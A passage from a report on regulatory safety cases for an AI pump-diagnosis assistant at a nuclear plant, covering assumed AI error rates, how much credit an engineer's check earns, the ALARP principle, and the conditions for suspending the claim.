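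The licensee must also decide how often to assume that the AI is wrong. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC knew of no method for quantifying an AI component's failure probability, so the most cautious assumption is that every diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the plant can tolerate a harmful result once in 10,000 diagnoses. Other protection may then miss at most one in 10,000 uncaught errors if the licensee takes no credit for the engineer's check, one in 3,000 if the check catches 70 per cent of errors, and one in 1,000 if it catches 90 per cent.

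Assuming that the AI is always wrong is very pessimistic, and some licensees will prefer to claim an error rate measured in a trial, plus a margin. That is easier to defend for common faults in familiar pumps than for unusual ones. But the calculation shows that even a well-tested human check contributes little to meeting a demanding target. With the check, the other protection can fail three to ten times as often and still meet the target, but only if it doesn't depend on the same engineer or the same AI output.

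British law also requires licensees to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Under its assessment principles, ONR generally prefers passive and automatic protection to human action. A licensee that could fit an interlock at reasonable cost would therefore struggle to justify relying on an engineer's vigilance instead. Adelard advises ONR that any use of AI must bring benefits that outweigh the risks it introduces, so a safety case cannot rely on the human check alone.

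The licensee should also state in the case when the claim no longer applies. For the pump assistant, the licensee could suspend the claim if the model changes, if an annual trial no longer supports a 70 per cent detection rate, or if the logs show that engineers have begun to open the AI's diagnosis first. Engineers would then diagnose the pumps without the assistant until a new trial supported the claim again.
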